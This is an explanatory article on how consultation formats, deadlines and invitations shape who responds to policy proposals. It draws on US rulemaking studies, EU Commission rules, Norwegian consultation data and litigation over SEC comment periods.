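# How Consultation Deadlines and Formats Shape Who Influences Technology Policy

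## What is a public consultation, and what does its organiser decide?

A public consultation is a formal invitation by a public body to comment on a policy before that body settles it. The body may be a ministry, a regulator, a city council or the European Commission, which drafts the laws of the European Union. The body publishes a document (a draft rule, a plan, sometimes just a list of questions), names a closing date, collects written replies and usually publishes some account of them. Respondents do not vote, and the organiser may decide against nearly all of them.

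Officials consult partly because they lack information. A company that will have to comply with a rule knows better than its regulator what compliance costs, and the people the rule is meant to protect know where the current one fails them. In *How Long Is Long Enough*, a law review article on American practice, Layne (2025) describes how comments can show an agency where compliance will be hard and what to revise before publication. Another argument for consultation is that fairness requires hearing people before a rule binds them.

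Consent is a less certain benefit. The hope is that people who have had their say will accept a result they dislike, and the European Union has written something like that hope into its treaties: Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Commission to carry out broad consultations. A hurried call can have the opposite effect, since, as Layne notes, it may leave the impression that the agency has already made up its mind. The last reason is protection in court. In the United States the comments join the administrative record, the file that a judge examines if someone sues over the rule, and an agency that can show it asked and answered is easier to defend. (This works for opponents as well. A detailed objection in the record is the first draft of a lawsuit.)

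These aims do not all call for the same design. An official who only wants technical information might do best to consult twenty well-chosen experts, but that would do very little for fairness or consent.

### The main kinds

Consultations differ mainly in who may answer and how the organiser must respond. United States federal agencies issue much of their binding regulation through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues the final rule with an explanation. An agency issues a request for information before it has proposed anything, and it has no duty to respond to the submissions.

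The European Commission's standard instrument is the call for evidence, a document of three or four pages that describes a problem and some possible solutions and invites reactions on the Commission's web portal, Have Your Say. For larger initiatives the Commission adds an online questionnaire, and it calls only the questionnaire a "public consultation". The Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023), a manual for its own staff, makes the questionnaire compulsory for initiatives with a full impact assessment, except on very technical subjects. The Commission does not have to reply to respondents individually, but its final report on the exercise should explain how far it took their views into account.

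All of these are open formats, in which anyone may answer. In a closed format the organiser picks the participants, typically for an expert group, a workshop or a round of meetings. The European Court of Auditors distinguishes the two in *‘Have your say!’* (2019), a review of 26 Commission consultations, and cautions that respondents to an open call select themselves, so their answers do not represent the population, however many arrive.

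The Commission has recently added more invitation-only formats, including "reality checks", which it uses to gather practical insights into how rules work. In *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the Commission's current reform sets no transparency, balance or registration requirements for these formats. This matters because the organiser of a closed format chooses who takes part.

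### One American rule, from notice to final text

The Federal Trade Commission, the United States consumer protection regulator, has a rule on how websites and apps may collect data from children under 13. In July 2019 it asked the public how well the rule was working and received more than 175,000 comments. It had not yet drafted changes to the rule, so this was effectively a request for information, though it wasn't called one, and the agency could use whatever it found useful in the replies.

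The formal procedure began on 11 January 2024, when the agency published a proposed new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, requires such a notice to state the legal authority for the rule and describe its substance. The public had 60 days, until 11 March, to comment.

Comments have legal weight at this stage. Courts expect an agency to respond to the significant ones, meaning those that would matter to the decision if they were right, and may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The final text must also be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so if the comments persuade an agency to do something quite different, it generally has to publish a new notice and start again.

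The commissioners approved the final rule in January 2025 and published it that April, with a long explanation that addressed the comments by topic. They kept a proposed requirement that companies get separate parental consent before passing children's data to third parties. Commenters had objected to a proposed limit on push notifications that draw children back to an app, and the commissioners dropped it. The rule took effect in June, well after the 30-day wait that the Act requires following publication.

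### The organiser's choices

Someone chose the 60-day period, the topics in the notice and the form in which the agency would take replies. Every consultation involves such decisions, and most of them look clerical. The Commission's manual is a good example because it sets out the Commission's own decisions in unusual detail.

| Choice | What the organiser settles | The European Commission's rule |
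|---|---|---|
| Timing | How far the policy has advanced when the call opens | A call for evidence during preparation, then another chance to comment once the Commission has adopted a proposal |
| Length | Days between opening and closing | 12 weeks for a questionnaire, usually 14 over the summer holidays |
| Background material | What respondents learn about the problem and the options | Three to four pages in plain language |
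| Questions | Which topics come up, and how technical they are | At most 10 pages, with general questions for citizens and specialised ones for experts |
| Answer options | Whether people tick boxes or write freely | Respondents may add position papers, letters or free text |
| Channel | Web form, email, post, meeting | The Have Your Say portal |
| Language | Who can read the call at all | All official EU languages for the call, with exceptions for very technical initiatives and specialised questionnaires |
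| Publicity | Who hears about it in time | Outreach, which the auditors found in need of improvement |
| Summary | How thousands of pages become a few | A factual summary within eight weeks of closing, then a report on all the consultation work |

Some of these choices visibly exclude people. A call published only in English is, in practice, closed to most people who do not read English. Other choices affect the answers people give. If a questionnaire offers three options for regulating a technology but not the option of leaving it alone, respondents who want that must write it in a free-text box, where it may go unread. The summary comes last and may matter most, since a minister or commissioner will probably read it instead of the submissions. An official who writes that "most respondents" favoured an option has chosen to count responses and has chosen which ones to include.

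The effect of each choice also depends on the others. A twelve-week consultation period is little help to people who hear about it in week eleven, and a plain-language summary is of limited use if the questions require legal training to answer.

### How long must a consultation last?

The United States has no statutory minimum comment period. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that agencies let interested people submit data, views or arguments in writing, and lawyers read this as a duty to allow a reasonable time, judged by the facts of each rule. The Act also lets an agency skip notice and comment when it has good cause.

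Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies should give the public a meaningful opportunity to comment, which in most cases means at least 60 days. President Obama repeated the figure in a later order. Layne stresses that the figure is guidance, so an agency does not break the law merely by allowing less time.

A second figure, 30 days, has an odd legal status. In 1994 the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to federal procedure, advised Congress to write a 30-day minimum into the Act. Congress has not done so, but in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) the Supreme Court referred to 30 days as the Act's minimum. Agencies also set their own periods. The Federal Communications Commission treats 30 days as its minimum, while the Department of Transportation generally allows 60, and both make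 exceptions for shorter or longer periods. The Office of the Federal Register mentions 180 days or more for complex rules. Courts have taken different approaches to deciding when a period is too short.

The Commission's standards are more precise, although they too are internal policy and not statute. They give the public 12 weeks to answer a questionnaire, four weeks to respond to a stand-alone call for evidence or to most draft technical measures under an existing law, and eight weeks to respond to a legislative proposal that the Commission has already adopted and sent to the Parliament and the member states.

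These standards are loosening. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), published in April, keeps 12 weeks as the norm for questionnaires but lets officials shorten this by up to six weeks when other consultations run on the same initiative. The Commission also intends to consult the public only once on each initiative, through either a call for evidence or a questionnaire. If calls for evidence still last the usual four weeks, the public may have much less time to respond than before. For urgent proposals the Commission will still publish a call for evidence "in principle", but the commissioner responsible for better regulation may waive the usual standards in exceptional cases.

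The Commission justifies the reform by saying that respondents complained of overlapping consultations and repeated requests for the same information. It also promises to exclude the main holiday periods from the count where it can. An April article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, argued that the reform risks turning treaty duties into matters of discretion. The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) reports that more than 60 civil society groups, trade unions and academics warned that it would make public consultations easier to skip. The reform's effects depend largely on the detailed guidelines, which the Commission was still revising in the summer of 2026, according to *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, a statement from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups.

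In the United Kingdom, a 2008 government code set 12 weeks as the normal minimum length for a consultation, but ministers abandoned it in 2012. Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 Consultation Principles, departments choose a "proportionate" period based on legal advice and the proposal's nature and impact. They should publish a response within 12 weeks of the consultation closing or explain why they have not. Since a 1985 dispute over school closures in the London borough of Brent, English judges have also held that a public body that consults must do so before it has settled on a decision, give enough reasons for people to answer intelligently, allow adequate time, which has no fixed length, and consider the replies conscientiously.

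### Taking part, taking a position and changing the policy

People arguing about consultations often confuse three separate facts: who responded, what they said, and whether the policy changed because of it. The Commission's consultation on seasonal clock changes shows how loosely these can be connected. It ran from 4 July to 16 August 2018, about half the standard length, and drew 4.6 million responses, more than any previous Commission consultation.

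About two thirds of the responses came from Germany, which has less than a fifth of the Union's people. Some 84% of responses favoured ending the clock changes. The Commission's president announced a proposal to do so on 12 September, four weeks after the call closed, but it then stalled among the member states. Neither who responded nor what they said was enough to predict the consultation's influence on policy.

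Influence here means a change in the policy that somebody can trace to a respondent. It is the hardest of the three to establish. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its limit on push notifications after commenters asked it to. This suggests influence, but the commissioners might have had doubts of their own. If a draft stays unchanged, the reason may be that its supporters persuaded the agency to keep it. A respondent's type also doesn't reveal their position, since two technology companies may ask for opposite things.

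### A measure of the mix

The first fact, at least, is countable. The stakeholder diversity index is the effective number of kinds of respondent in a consultation:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all submissions that came from group $i$. Ecologists use the same formula to count species and political scientists use it to count parties. If everyone belongs to one group the index is 1. If four groups send equal numbers it is 4, and the more one group dominates, the closer it falls to 1.

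Suppose a consultation receives 50 submissions: 30 from business, 10 from charities, 5 from academics and 5 from individual citizens. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.42, and 1 / 0.42 is 2.4, so the mix is about as varied as 2.4 equally sized groups. If the citizens and half the charities drop out, perhaps because the call was shorter, the remaining 40 submissions have shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the index falls to 1.7. Business still sends 30 submissions, but its share rises from 60% to 75%.

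The index measures how concentrated the responses are, but it does not show whether the dominant group is the one that the policy affects most. It would still be 2.4 if citizens had sent 30 submissions and business 5, instead of the reverse. It also gives a two-line email the same weight as a sixty-page brief.

Another weakness of the index is that it depends on how respondents are grouped. The Commission ran a four-week call for evidence on its own consultation rules from 7 January to 4 February 2026, as announced in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026). It received 288 submissions and sorted them into 11 groups, the largest being business associations (100), non-governmental organisations (65) and EU citizens (29). With these 11 groups, the index is 5.0. But the Commission lists companies separately from business associations,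 environmental and consumer organisations separately from other non-governmental ones, and EU citizens separately from non-EU citizens. Merging each of these sets lowers the index to 3.7 for the same submissions. Comparing two consultations on this index therefore makes sense only after sorting both sets of respondents into the same groups.

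## Who responds when anyone may respond?

Most proposed rules in the United States attract few comments or none. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, report that nearly a third of the rules federal agencies proposed in fiscal year 2018 drew no comments, and more than 45% drew between one and ten. Just over 12% drew between 11 and 100, leaving about one in ten with more than 100. On a typical rule, then, the only commenters may be a trade association and three companies.

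### Who sends the comments

In a 1998 study that researchers still cite, the political scientist Marissa Golden counted the comments on 11 rules, chosen at random from those that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed between 1992 and 1994. The rules drew between one and 268 comments each, with a median of 12. According to Coglianese's *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking* (2006), businesses sent 77% of the comments at the EPA and the traffic safety agency. No ordinary citizens commented on ten of the 11 rules. On the other, about housing for elderly and disabled people, they sent 9% of the comments.

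At the housing department, government bodies sent 75% of the comments. The skew towards industry elsewhere may therefore be part of a more general pattern, in which most respondents are the organisations that will have to apply the rule. The counts of zero citizen comments are also in some doubt. An official at the Department of Transportation later suggested that citizens may have sent postcards and form letters about some of the traffic safety rules, and that the agency left these out of the public file because they contained no relevant information.

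Other samples from the same period look similar. Coglianese's earlier study of the EPA's significant hazardous waste rules from 1989 to 1991 found that industry sent nearly 60% of the comments and individual citizens about 6%. Businesses commented on 96% of those rules, and individual citizens on about 40%.

The most detailed record concerns the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 of these rules, nearly the full set that the agency issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limits emissions from one kind of plant, such as coke ovens or boat builders. Law students used the index of each rule's docket, the public file on a rulemaking, to record the date, type and sender of every contact. Industry commented on all 90 rules and sent 81% of the comments, about 35 per rule. Public interest groups commented on 48% of the rules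 and sent 4% of the comments, 2.4 per rule. This mix scores about 1.5 on the stakeholder diversity index, however the remaining 15% is divided.

The EPA also logged contacts from before it published each proposal, although the law did not require this. In that period, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, by letter, phone or meeting, compared with nine for state regulators and 0.7 for public interest groups. The EPA's formal requests to companies for information added another 86 written exchanges per rule, so agency staff and the regulated industry had been in touch about 170 times before the public could comment. The logs are incomplete, but former EPA employees told the researchers that staff recorded contacts without regard to who made them.

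These highly technical rules each target one industry, and Wagner and colleagues note that the imbalance is larger than in other studies. In 40 lower-profile rules from four agencies, for example, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that business sent 57% of comments and public interest groups 6%. Evidence from before the proposal stage is also mixed. Rossi and Stack describe the logs that financial regulators kept while drafting the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. In those logs, 93.1% of the contacts were with financial institutions, their trade groups and law firms. But when Susan Webb Yackee surveyed commenters on 19 transportation rules, the people who reported early contact with the agency were a more even mix.

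None of these figures measures participation bias directly, which would require a list of everyone a rule affects. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), a study of 125 rules at three agencies, acknowledges that its methods cannot identify all the affected parties. An industry share of 81% might be reasonable for a rule on how boat builders test their resins, but it is harder to justify having no one speak for the people who breathe the air. The study also concludes from earlier research that only about half of the rules that affect the public draw any comments from outside the regulated industry and the occasional state or local government. That estimate rests partly on Golden's count and the air-toxics study, so it does not independently confirm them.

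### What it costs to respond

A respondent has to notice a consultation, understand it and write something before it closes, which is easier for a regulated company than for almost anyone else.

Few people read the Federal Register. When it existed only on paper, Coglianese recalls, comment periods were often well under way by the time a library had the issue on its shelves, and the press seldom covered proposed rules. Companies could pay a Washington law firm to watch for new proposals or rely on a trade association. In *Public Participation in Rulemaking at Federal Agencies* (2020), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, similarly complains that agencies rarely publicise calls for comment to the communities that the rules affect. In the air-toxics case, a plant that received a formal request for data knew, possibly years ahead, that a rule was coming, while environmental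 groups received no such request.

Early results from online commenting in the United States suggest that finding a call and posting a reply were not the main obstacles to responding. The federal government opened Regulations.gov, a single site for commenting on proposed rules, in January 2003. By October 2004 it had carried 9,800 comments, in a period when agencies proposed about 4,900 rules, or roughly two comments per rule. Some people may have found a rule there and emailed the agency directly. At the Department of Transportation, comments per rule rose nearly twentyfold between 1998 and 2000, after it put its dockets online, but one or two controversial proposals can produce a jump like that. In a random sample of 17 of the department's rules, a single proposal on the retirement age of airline pilots accounted for 83% of all comments.

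Coglianese concluded that the larger barriers are cognitive and motivational, since people must understand a proposal and care enough to spend time responding. That evidence comes from the first years of online commenting, but the 2018 figures, in which a third of rules received no comments, give little sign that the typical rule had come to receive more.

Understanding a proposal can be the hardest part of responding to it. An air-toxics rule depends on how much pollution a particular device removes in a particular kind of plant, which engineers at the regulated companies already know. Companies that have spent months talking to the agency also know why it chose one limit over another, while an outsider has to work that out from the published text. Wagner and colleagues expect that even public interest groups with expert staff will have to respond to only a few rules.

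Writing a comment that carries weight takes substantial resources. An electricity industry group once submitted four bound volumes, more than 500 pages, on a rule for power plants, while many of the citizens in Coglianese's hazardous waste study sent brief handwritten notes. Holm and Goodwin (2025) argue in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that the law adds to the difference, because judges mostly fault agencies for ignoring technical and legal arguments. A resident can easily describe what it is like to live beside a busy road, but an agency runs little legal risk if it ignores that account.

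### Who has enough at stake

Costs are only half of the explanation, because people accept them when enough depends on the result. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups with small individual stakes organise badly. In a simplified version, someone responds to a consultation if

$$q \times b > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the comment changes the outcome in their favour, $b$ is what that change is worth to them, and $c$ is the cost of noticing, understanding and writing.

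Suppose a rule would cost five firms $2 million each and save five million people $4 each. On these numbers it is a good rule, because it brings $20 million of benefits for $10 million of costs. A competent comment costs $20,000 to prepare and has a 5% chance of deciding the matter. Each firm can expect to gain $100,000 by commenting, so all five do. A member of the public can expect to gain only 20 cents, so nobody comments alone. A campaign group with 50,000 members has a combined stake of $200,000 and an expected gain of $10,000, which is half the cost of the comment. The group will also struggle to raise the money, because people save the $4 whether or not they pay a subscription. The agency therefore receives five comments against the rule and none in favour.

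The model leaves out conviction and anger, which also lead people to comment, and lawsuits, which give American respondents another reason to do so. Anyone who doesn't raise an objection in detail during the comment period generally loses the right to raise it in court. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that environmental groups had given up several challenges to an air-toxics rule because they had not filed written comments, a mistake that companies with lawyers on retainer are unlikely to make.

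Repeat players have a further advantage because they can spread the cost of lawyers, economists and people who know the agency over many consultations. Holm and Goodwin describe how such organisations "pack the record", raising as many issues as they can to use in a later lawsuit. Their examples include the American Gas Association, but also two large environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council.

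Some evidence suggests that the importance of repeat players can be overstated. Of the 1,607 participants that Coglianese tracked through the hazardous waste rules, 87% took part in only one, and Golden also found a strikingly different set of commenters on each rule. These findings could still fit the repeat-player account if companies commenting for the first time buy or borrow experience. A company's law firm or trade association may have written dozens of comments before, and trade associations commented on 80% of the hazardous waste rules. This is a guess about how the companies worked, since the counts show only whose name was on each comment.

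### When publicity helps

If this reasoning is right, a wider range of groups should respond when an issue matters to their supporters, and fewer when the questions are hard. In *Explaining Participation Bias in the European Commission's Online Consultations*, Røed and Wøien Hansen (2018) tested this on more than 350 consultations. They looked at how participation bias varied with each issue's technical complexity and its salience, meaning how prominent it was and how much it mattered to the groups' supporters.

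Salience reduced bias only when complexity was below average. On more complex subjects, the Commission could consult on a widely reported issue and still hear mainly from business and other well-resourced groups. This is discouraging for technology policy, where proposals are often both prominent and technical.

The study compares consultations as the Commission happened to run them, so it can't fully separate the effect of complexity from the effects of whatever goes with it. For example, very technical proposals may also be ones that mostly concern companies. Røed and Wøien Hansen also observe that the Commission's consultation documents usually gave readers less guidance on more complex issues, so part of the apparent effect of complexity could be due to poor explanation.

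### Counting submissions or weighing them

In the counts so far, business or government bodies usually far outnumber citizens, but other counts show the reverse. The law scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar examined three rules from the early 2000s and found that individuals had sent most of the comments on each. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* (2023), by Federico Holm and James Goodwin, covers 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules from the Biden administration, 98% of them sent by individuals.

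| Study | Rules | Number of comments | Largest group by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 11 rules at three agencies, 1992–94 | Median of 12 per rule | Business at two agencies (77%), government bodies at the other (75%) |
| Wagner and colleagues | 90 air-toxics rules, 1994–2009 | Average of 39 per rule | Industry (81%) |
| Yackee and Yackee | 40 lower-profile rules at four agencies | Average of about 42 per rule | Business (57%) |
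| Cuéllar | Law enforcement use of bank data, 2002 | 172 | Individuals (72%) |
| Cuéllar | Campaign finance, 2003 | About 1,100 | Individuals (nearly all) |
| Cuéllar | Licensing of nuclear power plants, 2001 | Over 1,400 | Individuals (98%) |
| Center for Progressive Reform | Five climate and energy rules | 52,715 in total | Individuals (98%) |

In these samples, organisations send more comments than individuals when a rule draws a few dozen, and individuals send more when it draws hundreds or thousands. The pattern is only suggestive because the researchers chose their rules in different ways. If it holds generally, business sends most of the comments on most rules, but individuals send most of the comments overall.

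Suppose nine rules each draw ten comments, eight of them from business. A tenth becomes a public controversy and draws 10,000, of which 100 come from business. The average business share across the ten rules is 72%, but business wrote 1.7% of all the comments. A researcher could use the same accurate data to argue either that industry dominates or that it barely takes part.

The stakeholder diversity index is about 1.5 for the air-toxics comments and about 1.04 for the climate and energy comments, so by this measure the rules with tens of thousands of individual comments drew a less varied response. The index doesn't settle the question of who responds when anyone may.

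Comment counts also don't measure content. Most of the individual comments on the five climate and energy rules were near-identical texts from mass comment campaigns. *Public Pressure*, a study of such campaigns, attributes more than 80% of public comments to the efforts of 100 organisations, most of them in public interest coalitions. A high share of comments from individuals may therefore reflect how many supporters a few groups can reach.

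Holm and Goodwin (2025) tried to measure the content of comments instead. Using a dataset of 88,925 comments on the same five rules, they built a dictionary of terms for topics such as compliance costs, health benefits, grid reliability and climate change, then counted how often each commenter used them. Organisations either covered many topics in detail or concentrated on one. The vast majority of individuals' comments came from fewer than ten templates, which were overwhelmingly about climate change. More than 52,000 comments from individuals used climate terms over 260,000 times, about five per comment, but contained little about anything else in the rules.

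Template text can crowd out a commenter's own experience, as it did in one comment on the highway emissions rule. In the first paragraph, a retired commuter who had cycled in five metropolitan areas over more than 40 years described how drivers' behaviour since the pandemic had made cycling harder. The rest is campaign text that many others also sent. By Holm and Goodwin's measure, the copied text is more technical, but the agency could have learned more from the first paragraph.

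The method has other limits. Long comments naturally contain more keywords, and when several organisations sign one comment, the method credits each of them with the whole text. Opposing groups can also use the same words. An environmental group and a gas association may both write about costs to poor households, one to support a rule and the other to attack it. The keyword counts show a skew towards organisations with expert staff, which in these five rules include environmental groups as well as energy companies, but they do not show that industry outweighed its opponents.

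Which measure to use depends on what the consultation is for. American administrative law treats comments as information, and Coglianese notes that agencies are not supposed to tally them as votes and generally don't. On that view, a thousand identical letters contain one argument, which officials should judge on its merits. Someone asking whether the process was fair needs a different figure, such as the share of rules on which an affected group sent anything at all. For public interest groups in the air-toxics study, that share was 48%. Mass mailings and long legal submissions can't inflate this figure much, but a group counts as present however little it sent.

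## Do short deadlines change who responds?

A good comment takes time, and some respondents have much less of it than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough reply to a proposed rule takes 60 hours of reading, checking and drafting. Two full-time staff at a trade association could finish it within a week. A volunteer who can spare five hours a week would need 12 weeks, and so would miss a 30-day or even a 60-day deadline.

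On these assumptions, cutting the deadline from 60 days to 30 would hardly affect the association, but the volunteer would lose half the available time. The calculation understates how long organisations need, though. A trade association has to circulate drafts among its members, a company's lawyers have to approve the text, and outside research takes weeks however many staff an organisation has. Staff also work on several consultations at once. If five 60-hour replies fall due in the same 30 days, the two employees finish about four days early, but with six they miss the deadline.

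One short deadline should therefore mainly exclude people with little time, but a cluster of them should start to hurt professionals too.

### Four thousand Norwegian consultations

Norwegian ministries publish the dates of each consultation, the list of those they invited and the names of those who answered. Bunea and Nørbech (2026), in *Do government invitations to consultations shape stakeholder participation in public policymaking?*, used these records to study 4,062 online consultations from 2009 to 2023, across every area of policy. They drew 251,153 submissions, including 104,460 from citizens. Half of the consultations received 24 submissions or fewer, 255 received none, and the largest received 22,106. About two thirds received no submissions from citizens.

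Consultations stayed open for 70 days on average, with a standard deviation of 32. After controlling for the number of invitations, document type, policy area and year, Bunea and Nørbech found that staying open 32 days longer than average was associated with about 9.2 more participants. Longer consultations were also more likely to receive at least one citizen response, and those that did tended to receive more. Their respondents were more diverse on the stakeholder diversity index, for which the researchers sorted respondents into 12 kinds.

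They call the effect on numbers quite modest, and nine more people is a small return on an extra month if the consultation already has hundreds. For the typical Norwegian consultation, with its two dozen submissions, even a few more would be noticeable. (The model is proportional, so a small consultation should expect a gain of fewer than nine.)

These associations don't show the effect of adding 32 days. Ministries choose how long to consult, and if they allow more time for proposals that many people care about, that interest could explain both the longer period and the extra responses. Bunea and Nørbech could not rule this out because they had no measure of how much media or public attention each proposal received. Length was also only one of several controls in a model built to study invitations. And since the average period was 70 days, the results are a poor guide to what happens when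 a ministry cuts a call from 30 days to ten.

The study also does not establish whether businesses send a larger share of submissions when deadlines are short, because its index does not show which groups sent the most.

The study focused mainly on invitations. Ministries sent 325,332, an average of 81 per consultation, mostly to organisations and public bodies, but anyone could respond. Each extra invitation was associated with about 0.5% more submissions. The link was strongest for draft laws, where an increase from 80 to 164 invitations, again one standard deviation, went with 31 more submissions. The corresponding figure was 26 for government reports, 16 for regulations and only five for EU directives that Norway had to implement. Diversity also rose with invitations. On draft laws, the 84 extra invitations went with an increase of about 0.4 in the diversity index, which averaged 4.2.

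The same doubt applies more strongly to invitations, although they seem easier to increase than time because a ministry can send another 84 emails in an afternoon. Ministries presumably invite more organisations when a proposal affects more of them, and Bunea and Nørbech treat the number of invitations as a sign of how wide a proposal's effects are. They also did not know which kinds of organisation had received the invitations.

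Two of the examples concern the internet. The culture ministry sent 388 invitations to a consultation on blocking unlicensed gambling websites, and 53 organisations and 185 citizens responded. The local government ministry sent 1,203 invitations to a consultation on an EU directive on making public websites accessible to disabled people, but few people were interested and only 47 organisations responded.

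Invitations seem to reach citizens through the organisations that receive them. In 2022 the petroleum and energy ministry consulted on opening parts of the seabed to mining and sent 158 invitations, including one to the environmental group WWF. The ministry heard from 85 organisations and 980 individuals. Many of the individuals sent almost identical texts, some naming WWF as the source. Organising responses like these takes time, because the organisation has to read the proposal, settle its position, write a text and get it to its members before the call closes. This may be one reason longer periods bring in citizens, although the study did not test it. The records also did not include the citizens' education or income, so the extra respondents could be people who were already well placed to take part.

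### How long American agencies allow

Official guidance in the United States mentions comment periods of 30 or 60 days, but agencies' practice varies more. For *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Steven Balla (2011) checked 1,298 notices and proposed rules that appeared in the Federal Register on 12 dates in 2010 and found the length of 703 comment periods. The mean was 39 days and the median 32. About a third of the periods lasted around 30 days, a fifth lasted 60 and a tenth lasted two weeks or less. Only 20 periods ran for 90 days or more. The volunteer in the calculation above could have completed 23 of the 60 hours in the median period.

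Some very short comment periods are less restrictive than they look. The Transportation Department usually allowed at least 30 days but occasionally only one week. An official there told Balla that the short periods often concerned actions the department could lawfully have taken without any public comment, and that it asked for comment briefly so that anyone with a fundamental objection could raise it.

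Balla advised against a legal minimum for comment periods because agencies routinely used short ones and the people he interviewed did not think this seriously harmed participation. A minimum might also slow down rules that need little discussion. Some interviewees feared it would discourage agencies from trying other forms of outreach, such as a second round in which people respond to each other's comments.

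He acknowledged weaknesses in this advice. He had not recorded how important each rule was, so he could not check whether agencies gave more time to major ones. His sample also mixed proposed rules with other notices, so the 32-day median is a weak guide to how agencies treat significant rules. Most importantly, he had interviewed no representatives of regulated firms and no advocates for health, safety or the environment. Of his 15 interviewees, six were serving officials and another six had previously worked for the federal government. These twelve were reassuring about the deadlines, but they had seen the process from the side of the government, which sets them.

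Balla suggested surveying commenters to test his conclusion, but noted that a survey would miss anyone who had not commented. Most research on deadlines has this problem, because people who run out of time usually leave no record. That June, the Administrative Conference recommended that agencies allow at least 60 days for significant regulatory actions and generally at least 30 for other rules.

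### Industry against short deadlines

Industry opposition to fast rulemaking at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is some evidence against the view that short deadlines favour industry. Layne reports that the agency proposed 52 rules in the first two and a half years under Gary Gensler, who became its chair in 2021. His two predecessors proposed 28 and 35. The average comment period in Gensler's first three years was 47 days, nearly 20% shorter than under previous chairs. These figures come from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body that was campaigning against the pace of the rules, but anyone can check the dates.

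In April 2022, 25 industry associations complained jointly to the SEC about its comment periods. One of the industry's main points was that it could not judge the combined effect of rules that affected one another because their comment periods often did not overlap. A dozen Democratic senators also reportedly wrote privately to SEC Chair Gary Gensler to ask for adequate time, and SEC staff told the agency's inspector general that shorter periods were reducing the feedback they received.

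This is evidence against the simple claim. Large financial firms employ lawyers and economists to write comments, and they still said they could not keep up, much as the calculation predicts when several deadlines coincide. But people who dislike a rule also have reasons to complain about its procedure, since more time delays the rule and a short period gives them an argument to use in court.

A short deadline can hurt industry and still increase its share of the comments. Suppose a 60-day consultation would draw 30 comments from business and 30 from everyone else, and cutting it to 30 days would reduce those numbers to 24 and 12. Business would have grounds to complain about losing six comments, but its share would rise from half to two thirds. It is unknown whether anything like this happened at the SEC, because the complaints were about firms' capacity to comment and nobody in the dispute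 produced a count of who had dropped out.

Firms within "industry" also have very different resources. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who opposed the pace of rulemaking, said that small and medium-sized investment advisers had told her they were too busy with existing rules to read proposed ones. She worried that the number of proposals would give the biggest companies more weight. Layne similarly reasons that if large associations were struggling, smaller commenters were probably struggling more. This is plausible, but Layne infers it from what the large associations said.

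### What the courts asked

Business groups also took their complaints to court. One case concerned proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote at company meetings. A 2020 SEC rule required these firms, among other things, to share their advice with the companies concerned and let clients see any reply. In November 2021, under Gensler, the SEC proposed to drop this requirement. It allowed 31 days for comment, from 26 November to 27 December, and refused requests for more time from an industry executive, a senator and a congressman.

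According to the federal appeals court opinion in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (6th Cir. 2024), the SEC's proposal for its 2020 rule drew 650 comments in 60 days, and its later proposal to repeal parts of that rule drew 61 in 31 days. The two calls differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of the deadline. The repeal covered only parts of the rule, and everyone involved had argued about the subject for years. Before the SEC published the repeal proposal, its staff had announced that they would not recommend enforcing the rule, and SEC Chair Gary Gensler had met some of the rule's critics. At a steady rate, 31 days would have brought in about 336 comments, so the shorter period does not easily explain a fall to 61.

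Two of the three judges upheld the 31-day comment period. They reasoned that the law requires a meaningful opportunity to comment, and that courts generally accept 30 days unless something unusual has happened. The business groups had not named anyone who wanted to comment and couldn't, or any argument they would have added with more time. Judge John Bush dissented, arguing that 60 days was the established norm and that the SEC had no urgent reason to refuse an extension. Several commenters had wanted more time to supply economic data.

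The business groups did better on other grounds. The Fifth Circuit had struck down the same repeal that summer because the SEC had not adequately explained why it was setting aside its earlier findings, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC's Rescission of Notice-and-Awareness Requirements for Proxy Advisors* (2024). The court did not decide whether the comment period was too short.

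The SEC initially allowed 45 days for comments on a rule about share buybacks, in which companies purchase their own stock. It later reopened the comment period twice, once briefly after a technical fault and once for 30 days because of a new tax. Business groups sued, arguing in part that the deadline was too short. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that the initial 45 days were enough and that choosing the best possible length was not the judges' job. It still found the rule unlawful, partly because the SEC had ignored the groups' comments, which included three suggestions for measuring the rule's costs and benefits, such as using existing databases on executive pay. The court gave the SEC 30 days to repair the rule. The SEC did not do so, and the court threw the rule out on 19 December 2023, as *Share Repurchase Rule vacated*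 (Tonkovic, 2023) reports.

Non-profit groups have won court rulings over comment periods. Late in the first Trump administration, the Justice Department allowed 30 days for comments on a rule that restricted immigration appeals, while it and another department were proposing several related rules. Legal aid and immigration groups sued in two courts, and both judges temporarily blocked the rule. According to Layne, the judges reasoned that the staggered proposals prevented people from considering how the rules fitted together. Financial firms later made much the same complaint about the SEC.

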